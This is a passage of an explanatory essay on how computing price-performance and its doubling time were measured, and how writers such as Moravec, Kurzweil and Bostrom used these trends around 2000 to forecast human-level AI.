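# Computing price-performance, doubling times and the early case for AGI

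## Computing trends and AI expectations around 2000

The price-performance of computing is the speed of a computer divided by its price. It rose through most of the twentieth century, and in the 1990s several writers used the rise to forecast when machines would match the human mind. They estimated how much computing a brain does, looked up how much a given sum bought, and calculated how many more years of growth would make the two equal. Most of their forecasts fell in the first few decades of the twenty-first century.

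### The forecasters and the measurers

In *Power and Presence*, Hans Moravec (1998), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power", and he used this to explain why AI had disappointed people for so long. A dollar bought far more computing in 1990 than in 1960, but over those thirty years AI researchers moved to ever cheaper machines, from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. The two changes cancelled out, so AI programs ran at about one million instructions per second the whole time, which Moravec compared to the brainpower of an insect. Around 1990 the machines stopped getting cheaper, so the programs began to benefit from better hardware, and by 1997 they had more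 than 100 million instructions per second. Moravec noted that machines were suddenly reading text, recognizing speech and driving across the country. The timing fits his explanation, but timing alone can't separate the effect of faster machines from that of better programs.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on speech recognition, made a broader case in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001). He treated cheaper computing as one instance of a general acceleration in technology, which he expected to lead to the "Singularity", a period of change so rapid that it breaks the continuity of human history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer, had used the word earlier, in a 1986 novel and a 1993 paper for a NASA-organized symposium. Vinge expected the break to come from the arrival of entities more intelligent than people.

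*How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), is the version of the early case for AGI that looks most like an academic argument. It defines its terms and covers the speed of the brain, the growth of hardware and the prospects for software in turn.

Two other researchers often cited in this debate tested the computing trend behind the forecasts. The Yale economist William Nordhaus reconstructed the cost of computing over more than a century. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi checked popular claims about the growth of computing against data on chips and prices.

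Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches humans across the whole range of mental tasks. The forecasters used other terms. Moravec wrote of "intelligent machines", Kurzweil of computers reaching "a human level of intelligence", and Bostrom of "human-level" AI and of superintelligence, meaning an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Mark Gubrud had used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, but few people picked it up. It came into wider use in the 2000s, after the AI researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel adopted it. Bostrom wrote "general artificial intelligence" in the original text of his paper and in a postscript of October 2005, then switched to "artificial general intelligence (AGI)" in a postscript of March 2008.

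Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI, but the difference matters less for the hardware forecasts than it might seem. Bostrom and Kurzweil both calculated the computing power a machine would need to do as much as a brain, and both expected machines to pass the human level soon after reaching it.

### The units of computing speed

Most of the literature of the 1990s gave speeds in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step of a program, such as adding two numbers or fetching a number from memory. Today people usually count FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, which are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Kurzweil used cps, or calculations per second, for both machines and brains, and Bostrom wrote "ops". Moravec put a personal computer of 1997 at a little over 100 MIPS, and Bostrom put the fastest supercomputer of that December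 at 1.5 trillion operations per second, roughly ten thousand times as much.

All of these units are imperfect measures of computing power. Tuomi pointed out that the work done by a million instructions per second varies greatly depending on whether each instruction handles one bit or a thousand. The number of instructions is also only loosely related to the chip's clock, the regular tick that drives its steps. Intel's 8088, an early personal computer processor, needed about twelve ticks for an average instruction, while processors of 2002 could finish three or more instructions in one tick. The processor is also only one part of a computer, and it spends much of its time waiting for memory and other devices, over links that Tuomi estimated were ten times slower than those inside the chip. He concluded that computing power depends on the task, so no single number can measure it.

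This problem is tolerable when comparing machines across a century, because an error of two or three times hardly shows when the machines differ by factors of billions. It is more serious when estimating the computing power of brains. Kurzweil's figure assumes that each connection between neurons performs 200 calculations per second, and it is far from obvious that such a "calculation" is equivalent to a processor instruction.

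### Why steady doubling makes a straight line

Each equal step up the vertical axis of a logarithmic chart multiplies the value by the same factor, instead of adding the same amount as on an ordinary chart. If the marks run 1, 10, 100, 1,000, each step is an order of magnitude, or about 3.3 doublings.

Suppose a computer bought for $1,000 has speed P₀ today, and that this speed doubles every d years. After t years the same money buys

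P(t) = P₀ × 2^(t/d)

Taking the logarithm of both sides gives

log P(t) = log P₀ + (t/d) × log 2

This is the equation of a straight line. Its height at any date is the level, or how much computing the money buys, and its slope depends only on the doubling time d. Two countries could have lines with the same slope even if computers cost ten times as much in one of them, so the slope alone doesn't determine the level. If the line bends upward, the doubling time is getting shorter, as both Moravec and Kurzweil believed their data showed.

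Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in growth. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies a quantity by about 1,000, doubling every 18 months by about 100, and doubling every two years by 32. Tuomi calculated that over four decades, a one-year doubling time produces eight orders of magnitude more growth than a three-year doubling time.

A logarithmic chart suits growth like this, but it makes departures from the trend look small. The curve that Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth century climbs about fourteen orders of magnitude, so a machine with a tenth of the expected speed sits only slightly below the line. The chart also makes the growth look effortless. In a 1997 interview, published in Scientific American as *Gordon E. Moore*, the Intel co-founder agreed that the smooth line hid many hard engineering struggles. He called the trend partly a self-fulfilling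 prophecy, because chip companies knew they had to stay on the curve to compete and spent what it took. Intel alone spent about $2.5 billion on research and development that year. Such a trend can be very reliable, but it lasts only as long as someone is willing and able to keep paying for it.

### What Moore said in 1965 and 1975

In 1965 the magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, director of research and development at the California chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, for an article for its 35th anniversary. Integrated circuits, which put many transistors and other components on one piece of silicon, were expensive and went mostly into military equipment. Moore wanted to convince customers that the circuits would become the cheap way to make electronics.

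Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, based his forecast on manufacturing cost. When more components share one piece of silicon and one package, each of them costs less. But a chip with more components is more likely to have a fault, and past a certain point the wasted chips push the cost per component back up. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some number in between. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and expected about 1,000 by 1970. It had been growing by "roughly a factor of two per year", and he saw no reason why the rate should not stay nearly constant for at least ten years, which implied 65,000 components by 1975.

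Moore's doubling therefore applied to the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component. He expected computers to get more powerful and cheaper as a result, but he gave no rate for either. He had drawn his line through only five data points, from the years 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, an entry on the history of the article. Microprocessor Report (2005) printed a fortieth-anniversary conversation between Moore and Carver Mead, the Caltech professor who had coined the name "Moore's law". In it, Moore recalled that he never had any idea the forecast would be precise.

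Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, broke the growth down into its causes in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). If complexity had doubled every year since 1959, it had grown about 65,000-fold. Moore attributed a factor of 20 to larger chips and a factor of 32 to finer lines, together a factor of 640. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that left less of the chip unused. Little unused space was left, so he thought such designs could contribute at most another factor of four. He predicted that by the end of the decade complexity would double about every two years.

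Tuomi criticized Moore's component counts. In 1965 Moore had counted components on the chips with the lowest cost per component, but by 1975 he was counting them on the most complex chips on the market. His 1975 chip was a memory device with 16,384 bits, and Tuomi could not see how it came to the roughly 64,000 components that the calculation required. Moore said in 2005 that the first decade had brought nine doublings, close to the ten he had predicted from only five data points.

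Tuomi's more general complaint was that chips are hard to date. A 16-kilobit memory chip could be placed in 1976, when it became available, or perhaps in 1983, when factories shipped the most. An analyst who can move each point on a graph by several years can easily produce a straight line.

### How it became a law about cheap computing

Moore told an interviewer in 1997, "I never said 18 months." The best account of the figure's origin comes from Dave House, a former Intel manager who hosted the 2005 event. House said that a doubling of transistors every two years was not much use for selling processors, but it allowed performance to double about every 18 months, so Intel advertised that instead. Customers then repeated the figure as if it described transistors. Moore, who was on stage, agreed and credited House with changing the number.

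This explains how the number spread, but not whether it was right. Three years earlier, Tuomi knew a version of the story in which a colleague of Moore's had combined the two-year rule with rising clock speeds. He objected that people were already quoting 18 months in the 1980s, when clock speeds were rising only slowly, so the two trends together could not have produced the 18-month figure.

The thing that was supposed to double changed as well. The table follows Tuomi's history of the successive versions.

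| Period | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 (Moore) | Components on the chip with the lowest cost per component | 1 year |
| 1975 (Moore) | Components on the most complex chips | 2 years |
| 1980s | Transistors on a chip | 18 months |
| Around 1990 | Processing power of a microprocessor | 18 months |
| 1990s | Computing power at a fixed cost | 18 months |

Each change of wording added an assumption. A claim about processing power assumes that designers turn extra transistors into speed. A claim about computing power in general also assumes that memory, storage and software keep up with the processor. A claim about cost depends on manufacturers' prices as well, which change with competition and demand as well as with technology. Tuomi allowed that any of these claims could still be true, regardless of what Moore had said. Each needs its own evidence, because data on transistors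 don't show how prices changed.

Bostrom and Kurzweil both knew that their versions of Moore's law differed from Moore's own. Bostrom began by stating that "processor speed doubles every eighteen months", then admitted in a note that "it is not clear what, exactly, Moore's law says". He proposed to keep the name but apply it to computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. In a postscript of August 2000 he explained that the date of superintelligence depends on how much computing someone can buy for, say, $100 million, not on how fast an individual processor runs. Kurzweil gave Moore's two-year figure correctly, but added that smaller circuits also run twice as fast, so computing power quadruples in the same two years. He too preferred to measure speed per unit of cost, and he thought it would keep rising after Moore's law in the narrow sense had ended, which he expected by 2019.

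Using price-performance was sensible because it is much closer to what AI researchers care about than transistor counts are. But it also meant that the forecasts could not rely on Moore's law and needed separate evidence about what computers cost and how fast they were.

### The claim

If the machine that a given budget buys is a thousand times slower than a brain, machines at that price need about ten doublings to catch up. That takes ten years if computing power doubles every year, fifteen if it doubles every 18 months and twenty if it doubles every two years. Bostrom and Kurzweil both said that raw speed would not be enough without the right software, and each had reasons for expecting the software to follow. But they based their dates on hardware. They argued that computing gets cheaper at a known rate and that a brain does a known amount of computing, so extending the trend on a logarithmic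 chart shows roughly when machines will match humans.

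## Price-performance: how much computing a dollar buys

Price-performance is a computer's speed divided by its price. A computer that runs at 500 MIPS and costs $2,000 has a price-performance of 250 MIPS per $1,000 on the date of sale. The phrase "price-performance per dollar" therefore counts the dollar twice. Some writers invert the ratio and give the cost of a unit of computing power, which falls as price-performance improves. Either way, the result is a level that can be calculated from one machine on one date.

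Price-performance is speed divided by price, and both numbers are hard to choose. There are several ways to measure speed. The price can be that of a chip or a whole machine, either in the dollars of its time or adjusted for inflation to a later year's. Different reasonable choices can give results more than ten times apart for the same computer.

### The VAX-11/780 as an example

Digital Equipment Corporation sold the VAX-11/780 computer from the late 1970s, and the industry later adopted it as a yardstick for speed. By convention it runs at exactly 1 MIPS. A "50 MIPS" computer therefore runs a standard test program fifty times as fast as the VAX, however many instructions it executes. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002) lists the machine at $256,000 in 1978, which gives 0.0039 MIPS per $1,000 under this convention.

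Other measures of speed give other answers. According to the same list, the VAX could do 2.5 million additions per second but only 156,000 multiplications. Moravec had devised a measure that combines the two, with seven additions for every multiplication. An addition took the VAX 0.4 microseconds and a multiplication took 6.4, so the average time per operation was

(7 × 0.4 + 6.4) / 8 = 1.15 microseconds

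or about 870,000 operations per second. Moravec's full formula also gives credit for memory and for the length of the numbers a machine handles. Nordhaus used a formula as well, and his index puts the VAX at 6.38, although he wrote that he had scaled his units so that the VAX would come out at 1.

The price also depends on whether we adjust for inflation, which roughly halved the value of the dollar between 1978 and 1996. In 1996 dollars, the VAX cost $531,000.

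| Speed of the VAX | Price of the VAX | MIPS per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS (convention) | $531,000 (1996 dollars) | 0.0019 |
| 1 MIPS (convention) | $256,000 (1978 dollars) | 0.0039 |
| 6.38 MIPS (Nordhaus's index) | $531,000 (1996 dollars) | 0.012 |
| 6.38 MIPS (Nordhaus's index) | $256,000 (1978 dollars) | 0.025 |

The highest figure is thirteen times the lowest, a gap of nearly four doublings. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) gave a speed of 1 MIPS and a price of $100,000 for the VAX computers that AI groups bought in the early 1980s. That is 0.01 MIPS per $1,000, near the middle of the range, though the date is slightly later and the model may be cheaper.

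All of these figures divide by the purchase price. Nordhaus instead calculated the hourly cost of using a machine, as if the owner were renting it. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), he charged 10 percent a year for interest and 10 percent for depreciation, and assumed that the machine runs 2,000 hours a year. The VAX then costs about $53 an hour in 1996 dollars. The operating costs in his 2002 list add 87 percent, for a total of about $99. For a large machine of that period, the purchase price therefore leaves out almost half the cost of computing.

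### Instructions and benchmarks

Even a true count of instructions per second is a poor way to compare machines with different designs. Some processors have 200 to 400 different instructions, many of them elaborate, while others have only 30 to 50 simple ones. A program usually needs more of the simple instructions to do the same work, so a high count may reflect a simple instruction set rather than a fast machine. Nordhaus compared using MIPS to judging an engine by its revolutions per minute instead of its speed, fuel economy and safety.

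Anders Sandberg, a researcher in computational neuroscience, raised the same problem with Moravec's forecast in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998). He thought MIPS probably worked well for similar programs on similar machines, but he doubted that we could learn much from it about very different systems. He didn't think this invalidated the forecast, because nobody had a better measure and he expected the estimates to be good only to an order of magnitude anyway, which would make errors in the unit less important.

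Moravec replied that he used MIPS only as a convenient common notation. His numbers for recent machines came from benchmark suites, which are collections of programs that test a computer's memory as well as its processor. He counted one point on Spec-92 as 1 MIPS, one on Spec-95 as 40 MIPS and one on MacBench as 0.66 MIPS. He said the suites usually agreed to within a factor of two and were fairly representative of the performance most programs get.

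This works well for the computers of the 1990s, but those of the 1950s never ran the suites, so their speeds come from formulas like the one above. Such a formula can be off by a factor of six, as it was for the VAX.

Benchmarks can also give different rates of improvement for the same computers. Nordhaus and his assistant Eric Weese compared two benchmarks on the same 30 personal computers, from December 1998 to November 1999. The scores were closely correlated, but one benchmark showed an improvement of 38 percent a year and the other 24 percent. They asked the publishers why and got no explanation. The choice of unit also affects measured growth over longer periods. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, compared several price histories in *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), citing an analysis by Sandberg and Bostrom in which MIPS per dollar grew faster than FLOP/s per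 dollar.

Ideally, a benchmark would weight each task by its importance to the user. Nordhaus found that no existing benchmark did this. The SPEC suite of 2000, for example, included a particle physics program that few home users would run. The right benchmark for an AI forecast would have been the program an intelligent machine runs, but in 1998 nobody knew what that program was.

### Peak speed and delivered speed

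Manufacturers often advertise a device's theoretical maximum speed, but users get a lower speed, sometimes only slightly lower. Rik Blok noted in *Trends in Computing (2011)* that his 56-kilobit modem never sustained a connection faster than 46 kilobits per second, so he used 46 in his calculations.

Parallel computers are a harder case, because the gap depends on the program. The economist Robin Hanson had asked Moravec whether AI researchers really lacked fast machines before 1990, since he thought some had used Connection Machines. Thinking Machines made these computers, and several AI laboratories had received a CM-2 with 4,096 small processors linked in a grid. Moravec replied that during a sabbatical at the company in 1992, he had tried to use a CM-2 to run a program that built up a map of a robot's surroundings from its sensor readings. The program had to align two grids of data repeatedly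 in different positions, and each realignment meant sending data between processors over slow links.

He tried about half a dozen ways of arranging the work and never got more than about 40 MIPS. The Sparc-2 workstation on his desk delivered 20. Two such workstations would have matched the CM-2 and been cheaper and easier to program.

Moravec said that other users had the same experience and that the CM-2s in AI laboratories got very little use, which suggests that the problem was not just his choice of arrangement. He described the machine as very good for cellular automata and finite element calculations, in which each point on a grid mostly needs data from its neighbours. So it would be misleading to give the CM-2's speed as either 40 MIPS or the sum of what its 4,096 processors can do separately. Its price-performance was high for some programs and poor for others, including the ones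 Moravec cared about.

Special-purpose hardware widens the gap much further. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had 256 chips designed only to process chess positions and examined 200 million positions per second. A chess program on an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS for chess and about 1,000 MIPS for anything else.

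Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who also commented on Moravec's paper, thought builders could get around this limitation with chips that a user can rewire through software. He guessed that a chess evaluator would fit on a $20 chip, so 256 of these chips would cost less than $6,000 and could also do other jobs. Moravec agreed that special hardware is sometimes worthwhile, but said the advantage might not last. Motorola, for instance, was leaving the modem hardware business because ordinary processors had become fast enough to do a modem's work in software.

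Official rankings can have this problem too. The list of the world's fastest supercomputers uses a single benchmark, which solves a large set of linear equations. Nordhaus thought the builders had probably tuned their machines to it.

### Whose price, and in what money

The processor accounts for only part of a computer's price. In late 2005 an Intel Pentium 4 chip cost $218, and the Dell desktop computer containing it cost $809. The other $591 covered the disk, case, software, assembly and other costs. The chip alone therefore had 3.7 times the price-performance of the whole computer, although the speed was the same and the chip was unusable without a computer. A series that switches from whole machines to chips partway through would show a false jump in price-performance.

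Comparisons over long periods also need a correction for inflation. Constant dollars show how much computing someone must give up to buy other goods. Nordhaus also measured computing against wages, which shows how many hours of work it takes to pay for a calculation. Between 1850 and 2006, the amount of computing that a constant dollar bought rose 7.1 trillion times, while the amount that an hour's wages bought rose 73 trillion times. The second figure is about ten times larger because wages grew faster than prices in general. The wage measure is suited to judging whether a machine is cheaper than a person, while constant dollars are suited to working out what a fixed budget buys.

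The measured trend also depends on which machines are included. In Nordhaus's list, two computers from 1960, Digital's PDP-1 and the IBM 1620, differ by a factor of more than 200 in the cost of computing power, so a chart of the best machines would have looked very different that year from a chart of typical ones. The choice mattered far less by 1995, when the four computers he lists were all within a factor of two of each other. Moravec saw the same narrowing in his data and suggested that stronger competition was driving the worse machines off the market.

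Very large machines remained an exception. IBM listed its Blue Horizon supercomputer at $50 million, or about $30,000 for each billion FLOP/s. Nordhaus calculated in 2002 that this was about ten times what the same speed cost in IBM's personal computers. This matters for forecasts that assume a large budget, because $50 million spent on one supercomputer buys much less than 25,000 times the speed of a $2,000 computer.

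The operator's skill made a similar difference before computers. In Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion competed against the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator. The abacus champion added 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, against 120 for the calculator, and won four of the five contests. Nordhaus estimated that a champion with an abacus was about four and a half times as fast as a person with pencil and paper. But he estimated from the requirements of Japanese licensing examinations that someone with the lowest grade of licence was only about 10 percent faster.

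### Four price histories

Moravec's chart, *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998), plots the MIPS per $1,000 of 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. According to its caption, students in a computer architecture class at New York University supplied the data for 1987 to 1994. Moravec reported that mechanical and electromechanical calculators had become a thousand times as fast as hand calculation by 1940. Over the next forty years, the computing available at a given cost rose another millionfold. He wrote that a cheap personal computer in 1990 offered 1 MIPS for $1,000. Nordhaus's list for that year includes a Macintosh IIfx at about the same level and a Dell 320LX at about 4 MIPS per $1,000, so the two sources agree reasonably well for 1990.

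Kurzweil also plotted speed per $1,000, for a smaller set of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Machines tend to become well known because they did something better than their rivals, so his sample probably leans toward the best machines of each period. This matters less when measuring progress over a century than over five years.

Nordhaus's series is the most carefully documented of the four. He started from Moravec's list but found little documentation for it and some errors, so he set out to check the figures against original sources. His 2002 version has 187 devices and the 2007 version has 253. The series starts with a person using pencil and paper. In the 2007 version, someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds has one unit of computing power. Nordhaus took the speed of manual arithmetic partly from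 his own tests and partly from a 1909 book by the Burroughs Adding Machine Company. According to the book, a clerk needed nine minutes to add a long column by hand and one and a half minutes with a Burroughs machine.

No single test works for both that clerk and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked several tests together. He used addition times for the early calculators, formulas based on a machine's arithmetic and memory for most computers up to the 1970s, and benchmark suites for later ones. Small errors at each link could add up. To check for this, his colleague Ray Fair had a 1.7 GHz Dell computer do a trillion additions, which took 315 seconds, and 100 billion multiplications, which took 60 seconds. These times make the Dell 470 billion times as fast as a person by Moravec's formula, compared with 410 billion times by Nordhaus's chain of tests. The two figures are remarkably close for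 a comparison across a century and a half, though the check covers only arithmetic.

Computer performance has improved by between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times since manual computing, according to the headline result of the 2007 paper. The range is wide because it covers several measures, not all of which are price-performance. In the paper's main table, the gain is about 2 trillion times for speed alone, 7.1 trillion for computing per constant dollar and 73 trillion for computing per hour of wages.

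The early part of the series is much less reliable than the rest. Nordhaus and Weese collected data on 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered the prices and speeds of only 12 of them reasonably reliable. Estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three. Nordhaus found that the best machines before the Second World War were 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, well below Moravec's thousandfold gain. This disagreement matters little for the level of computing power in 2000, but it changes the early shape of the curve.

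His first version, from 2001, measured computing in millions of "standard operations" per second, a weighted mixture of additions and multiplications. AI Impacts noticed that the scale on the 2001 version's main chart differed from Moravec's by about seven orders of magnitude and concluded that the axis was probably mislabelled. Such an error would not change the slope of the line, but anyone who read the cost of a brain-sized computer off the chart would be wrong by a factor of about ten million.

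Blok worked on a much smaller scale. In 1993 he began recording prices every month from the advertisements of local shops in Canada, to check a claim he had heard that computers doubled in performance every year or two. He tracked processors, memory, disks and modems suited to a personal computer costing less than 2,000 Canadian dollars. He measured processor speed per dollar in megahertz, or millions of clock ticks per second. Newer processors do more work per tick, so he multiplied the clock rate by a factor estimated from benchmarks of games and other programs. By his estimates, Intel's Core i7 did about 43 times as much work per tick as the 386DX of the 1980s.

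Blok's prices describe one local market, but shops actually advertised them, and the monthly records show short-term changes that a chart of the whole century would not, including several that had little to do with what engineers could build. Processor performance per dollar dipped every December, probably because shops raised their prices for Christmas. The amount of memory a dollar bought hardly changed until November 1995, then rose sharply. Blok understood that a monopoly on memory modules had collapsed around that time. He attributed another disturbance, at the end of 2001, to apparent price fixing.

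The three long histories share much of their data, so the broadly similar rise they show after 1940 is not fully independent confirmation. AI Impacts found that Nordhaus had taken many of his figures from Moravec. The source lists for two of Kurzweil's charts, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm, Calculations* and *Exponential Growth of Computing*, both include Moravec's file of computer data. Nordhaus's checking gives his version some independent weight. Blok's records and John McCallum's list of processor prices are independent of all three histories. Sandberg and Bostrom used McCallum's list, and Nordhaus drew on it for later machines.

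### Hedonic price indexes

Government statisticians also measure computer prices, to work out how much of a country's spending on computers reflects inflation and how much reflects better machines. They can't compare average prices from one year to the next directly, because the computers improve. A hedonic price index accounts for this improvement by estimating what buyers pay for each feature.

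Suppose that last year's typical computer cost $1,500, ran at 300 MIPS and had a 10-gigabyte disk. A statistician compares the prices of many models on sale last year and finds that each extra 100 MIPS added $200 to the price and each extra gigabyte of disk added $50. This year's typical computer also costs $1,500, but it runs at 600 MIPS and has a 14-gigabyte disk. At last year's prices, the extra speed would have added $600 and the extra disk space $200, so the machine would have cost $2,300. Because it now costs $1,500, the price index falls by 35 percent.

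Nordhaus would have looked only at performance. Speed has doubled at the same price, so by his measure the cost of computing has fallen by 50 percent.

Real data show the same kind of gap. The table gives the inflation-adjusted yearly fall in prices, as Nordhaus reported in 2007. It includes academic studies by Ernst Berndt and Neal Rappaport, who used a hedonic method, and by Paul Chwelos, who used a measure of performance. The rates are logarithmic, so a price that halves every year is listed as falling 69 percent a year.

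| Price index | Period | Yearly fall in real price |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripherals (US Bureau of Economic Analysis) | 1969–2004 | 18.7% |
| Personal computers (US Bureau of Economic Analysis) | 1990–2004 | 28.6% |
| Personal computers and workstations (US Bureau of Labor Statistics) | 1993–2004 | 31.2% |
| Desktop computers (Chwelos) | 1990–1998 | 37.2% |
| Personal computers (Berndt and Rappaport) | 1989–1999 | 38.3% |
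| Computing power (Nordhaus) | 1969–2005 | 50.7% |
| Computing power (Nordhaus) | 1990–2002 | 57.5% |

Nordhaus offered several explanations. The broadest official index includes printers, terminals and other equipment whose prices fell more slowly than those of computers. The official indexes also price a computer by its parts and features rather than by a direct measure of its performance. One list of features that the Bureau of Labor Statistics used until 2003 included clock speed, memory and disk size, along with items such as speakers and a DVD drive. An index like this is accurate only if the prices of the parts reflect how much each contributes to the computer's value.

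He gave most weight to the fact that computers increasingly do much more than compute. His example is the Dell computer with the $218 processor. Most of its price went on other things, which probably got cheaper more slowly than processors did. But his calculation suggests that the effect is small over long periods. If computing accounted for the whole price of a computer in 1965 and only a quarter of it in 2005, leaving out the rest would raise the yearly fall from 45 to 48 percent. The gap between his index and the broadest official one is about 30 points. In 2002 he had called that gap "quite disturbing" and admitted that the reasons for it were not clear.

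Hedonic estimates also have a practical weakness, because the values they assign to features are unstable. Nordhaus pointed to a careful study by Berndt, Rappaport and Zvi Griliches, in which the estimated value of speed changed by more than a factor of ten from one year to the next. Memory and disk space seemed to add to a computer's price in some years and reduce it in others. The study's estimates of how fast desktop computer prices fell between 1989 and 1992 ranged from 9.7 to 36.6 percent a year, depending on how the equations were set up.

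Kurzweil made a more basic objection, arguing that what buyers will currently pay for a feature is the wrong measure of its worth. In the example above, they would pay only $600 for a second 300 MIPS, even though it doubles what the computer can do, so the index records the doubling as a $600 improvement.

Whether that is a mistake depends on what the index is for. A person who writes letters on a computer may gain little from a processor that is twice as fast, and a statistician measuring living standards is right to take that into account. Nordhaus himself found signs that ordinary programs such as spreadsheets sped up much less between 1992 and 2002 than the scientific programs in the SPEC suite. But someone who wants to know when machines will have enough computing power to match a brain has to count operations, regardless of how much ordinary users value them.

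## Doubling time: how fast that amount grows

A doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double, and two computers from different years are enough to calculate one. The VAX-11/780 of 1978 cost $256,000 and ran at 1 MIPS. By Moravec's figures, a personal computer of 1990 offered the same speed for $1,000. A given sum therefore bought 256 times as much computing after twelve years. That is eight doublings, so price-performance doubled every 18 months between these two machines.

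### The formulas

If price-performance was P₁ in year t₁ and P₂ in year t₂, the doubling time in years is

T = (t₂ − t₁) / log₂(P₂ / P₁)

The base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings between the two dates, and it need not be a whole number. A tenfold rise, for example, is 3.32 doublings.

Economists usually report a yearly growth rate instead. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year has a doubling time, again in years, of

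T = log 2 / log(1 + g)

Nordhaus found in 2001 that computing power had grown by an average of 55 percent a year since 1940. At that rate, it doubles every 1.58 years, or 19 months (log 2 divided by log 1.55). The common shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage rate is accurate only for small rates and would give 15 months here.

Many studies report how fast the price of computing fell, which needs a different formula. If the price falls by a fraction f each year, the same money buys 1/(1 − f) times as much, so

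T = log 2 / log(1/(1 − f))

If the price of computing falls by 50 percent a year, the amount a fixed sum buys grows by 100 percent a year. The table converts four common doubling times into the other forms.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Fall in price per year | Growth over a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | 50% | 1,024 times |
| 18 months | 59% | 37% | 102 times |
| 24 months | 41% | 29% | 32 times |
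| 36 months | 26% | 21% | 10 times |

It is easy to apply the wrong formula. The logarithmic rates that Nordhaus used in 2007 need a third formula, 0.693 divided by the rate. His figure of 50.7 percent a year for 1969 to 2005 therefore means a doubling time of 16 months. Treating it as an ordinary fall in price would give 12 months, and treating it as a growth rate would give 20. AI Impacts instead reports the number of years that price-performance takes to rise tenfold. Multiplying that number by 0.301 gives the doubling time.

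### Rate and level

Given a doubling time, we can express a difference in price-performance as a delay, though the doubling time doesn't determine the level of price-performance itself. If computers cost ten times as much in one country as in another, and price-performance doubles every 18 months in both, the first country stays five years behind the second.

An error that multiplies every measurement by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, because the factor cancels in the ratio of P₂ to P₁. The mislabelled axis that AI Impacts suspected in Nordhaus's 2001 chart would be an error of this kind, so it would leave the growth rate of 55 percent a year unchanged. But the error would be seven orders of magnitude, or 23 doublings. At 19 months each, estimates from the chart of when a dollar would buy a given amount of computing would be wrong by 37 years.

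Errors that affect only one of the two measurements don't cancel. Nordhaus's index gives the VAX a speed of 6.38 instead of 1. If an analyst used that figure for the VAX but kept the conventional 1 MIPS for the personal computer of 1990, price-performance would appear to have risen only 40-fold, and the calculated doubling time would be 27 months instead of 18. This kind of error is a risk in histories such as Nordhaus's, which link several tests of speed.

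Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 analysis shows that the doubling time depends on the unit used. According to AI Impacts, they estimated that a computer's speed in FLOP/s rises roughly as its speed in MIPS to the power of 0.89. A machine with 1,000 times the MIPS would therefore have only about 470 times the FLOP/s, and the doubling time in FLOP/s would be 12 percent longer. Their price data show a larger gap. MIPS per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years, doubling every 20 months, with a statistical margin of 19 to 21 months. FLOP/s per dollar took 7.7 years to rise tenfold, doubling every 28 months, with a margin of 23 to 33 months. These ranges don't overlap, so scatter in the data is unlikely to explain the difference.

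### Kurzweil's two computers

Kurzweil compared a 1967 computer that ran at 0.25 MIPS with a 2003 notebook computer that ran at 1,000 MIPS and cost $2,000. The notebook cost about a thousandth as much, which puts the older machine's price at roughly $2 million.

| | 1967 | 2003 | Improvement | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.25 MIPS | 1,000 MIPS | 4,000 times | 12 | 36 months |
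| Price | About $2 million | $2,000 | 1,000 times | 10 | 43 months |
| Price-performance | 0.000125 MIPS per $1,000 | 500 MIPS per $1,000 | 4 million times | 22 | 20 months |

The improvements in speed and price multiply, so their doublings add up. Twelve doublings of speed and ten halvings of price make 22 doublings of price-performance in 36 years, or one every 19 to 20 months, which is faster than either speed or price improved alone. Claims that computers double every three years and that they double every 20 months can therefore both be true of the same two machines, if the first refers to speed and the second to price-performance.

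The doubling time depends little on the exact price of the old computer, because the comparison covers such a long period. If the price were wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the doubling time would still be between 17 and 23 months. Over five years, the same error could hide the growth completely.

The choice of machines is a bigger weakness. One is a multimillion-dollar computer for an institution and the other is a consumer product, so some of the four-million-fold gain may come from comparing different types of computer. If another machine on sale in 1967 offered 200 times as much computing per dollar, a gap like the one between Nordhaus's two computers of 1960, starting from that machine would lengthen the doubling time from 20 months to 30.

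The doubling time for speed also depends on which machines are compared. A buyer with $2 million in 2003 could have bought a computer much faster than a notebook. Our World in Data reports that the computational capacity of computers doubled every 18 months from 1975 to 2009, twice as fast as in Kurzweil's example.

### The dispute of 2002 and 2003

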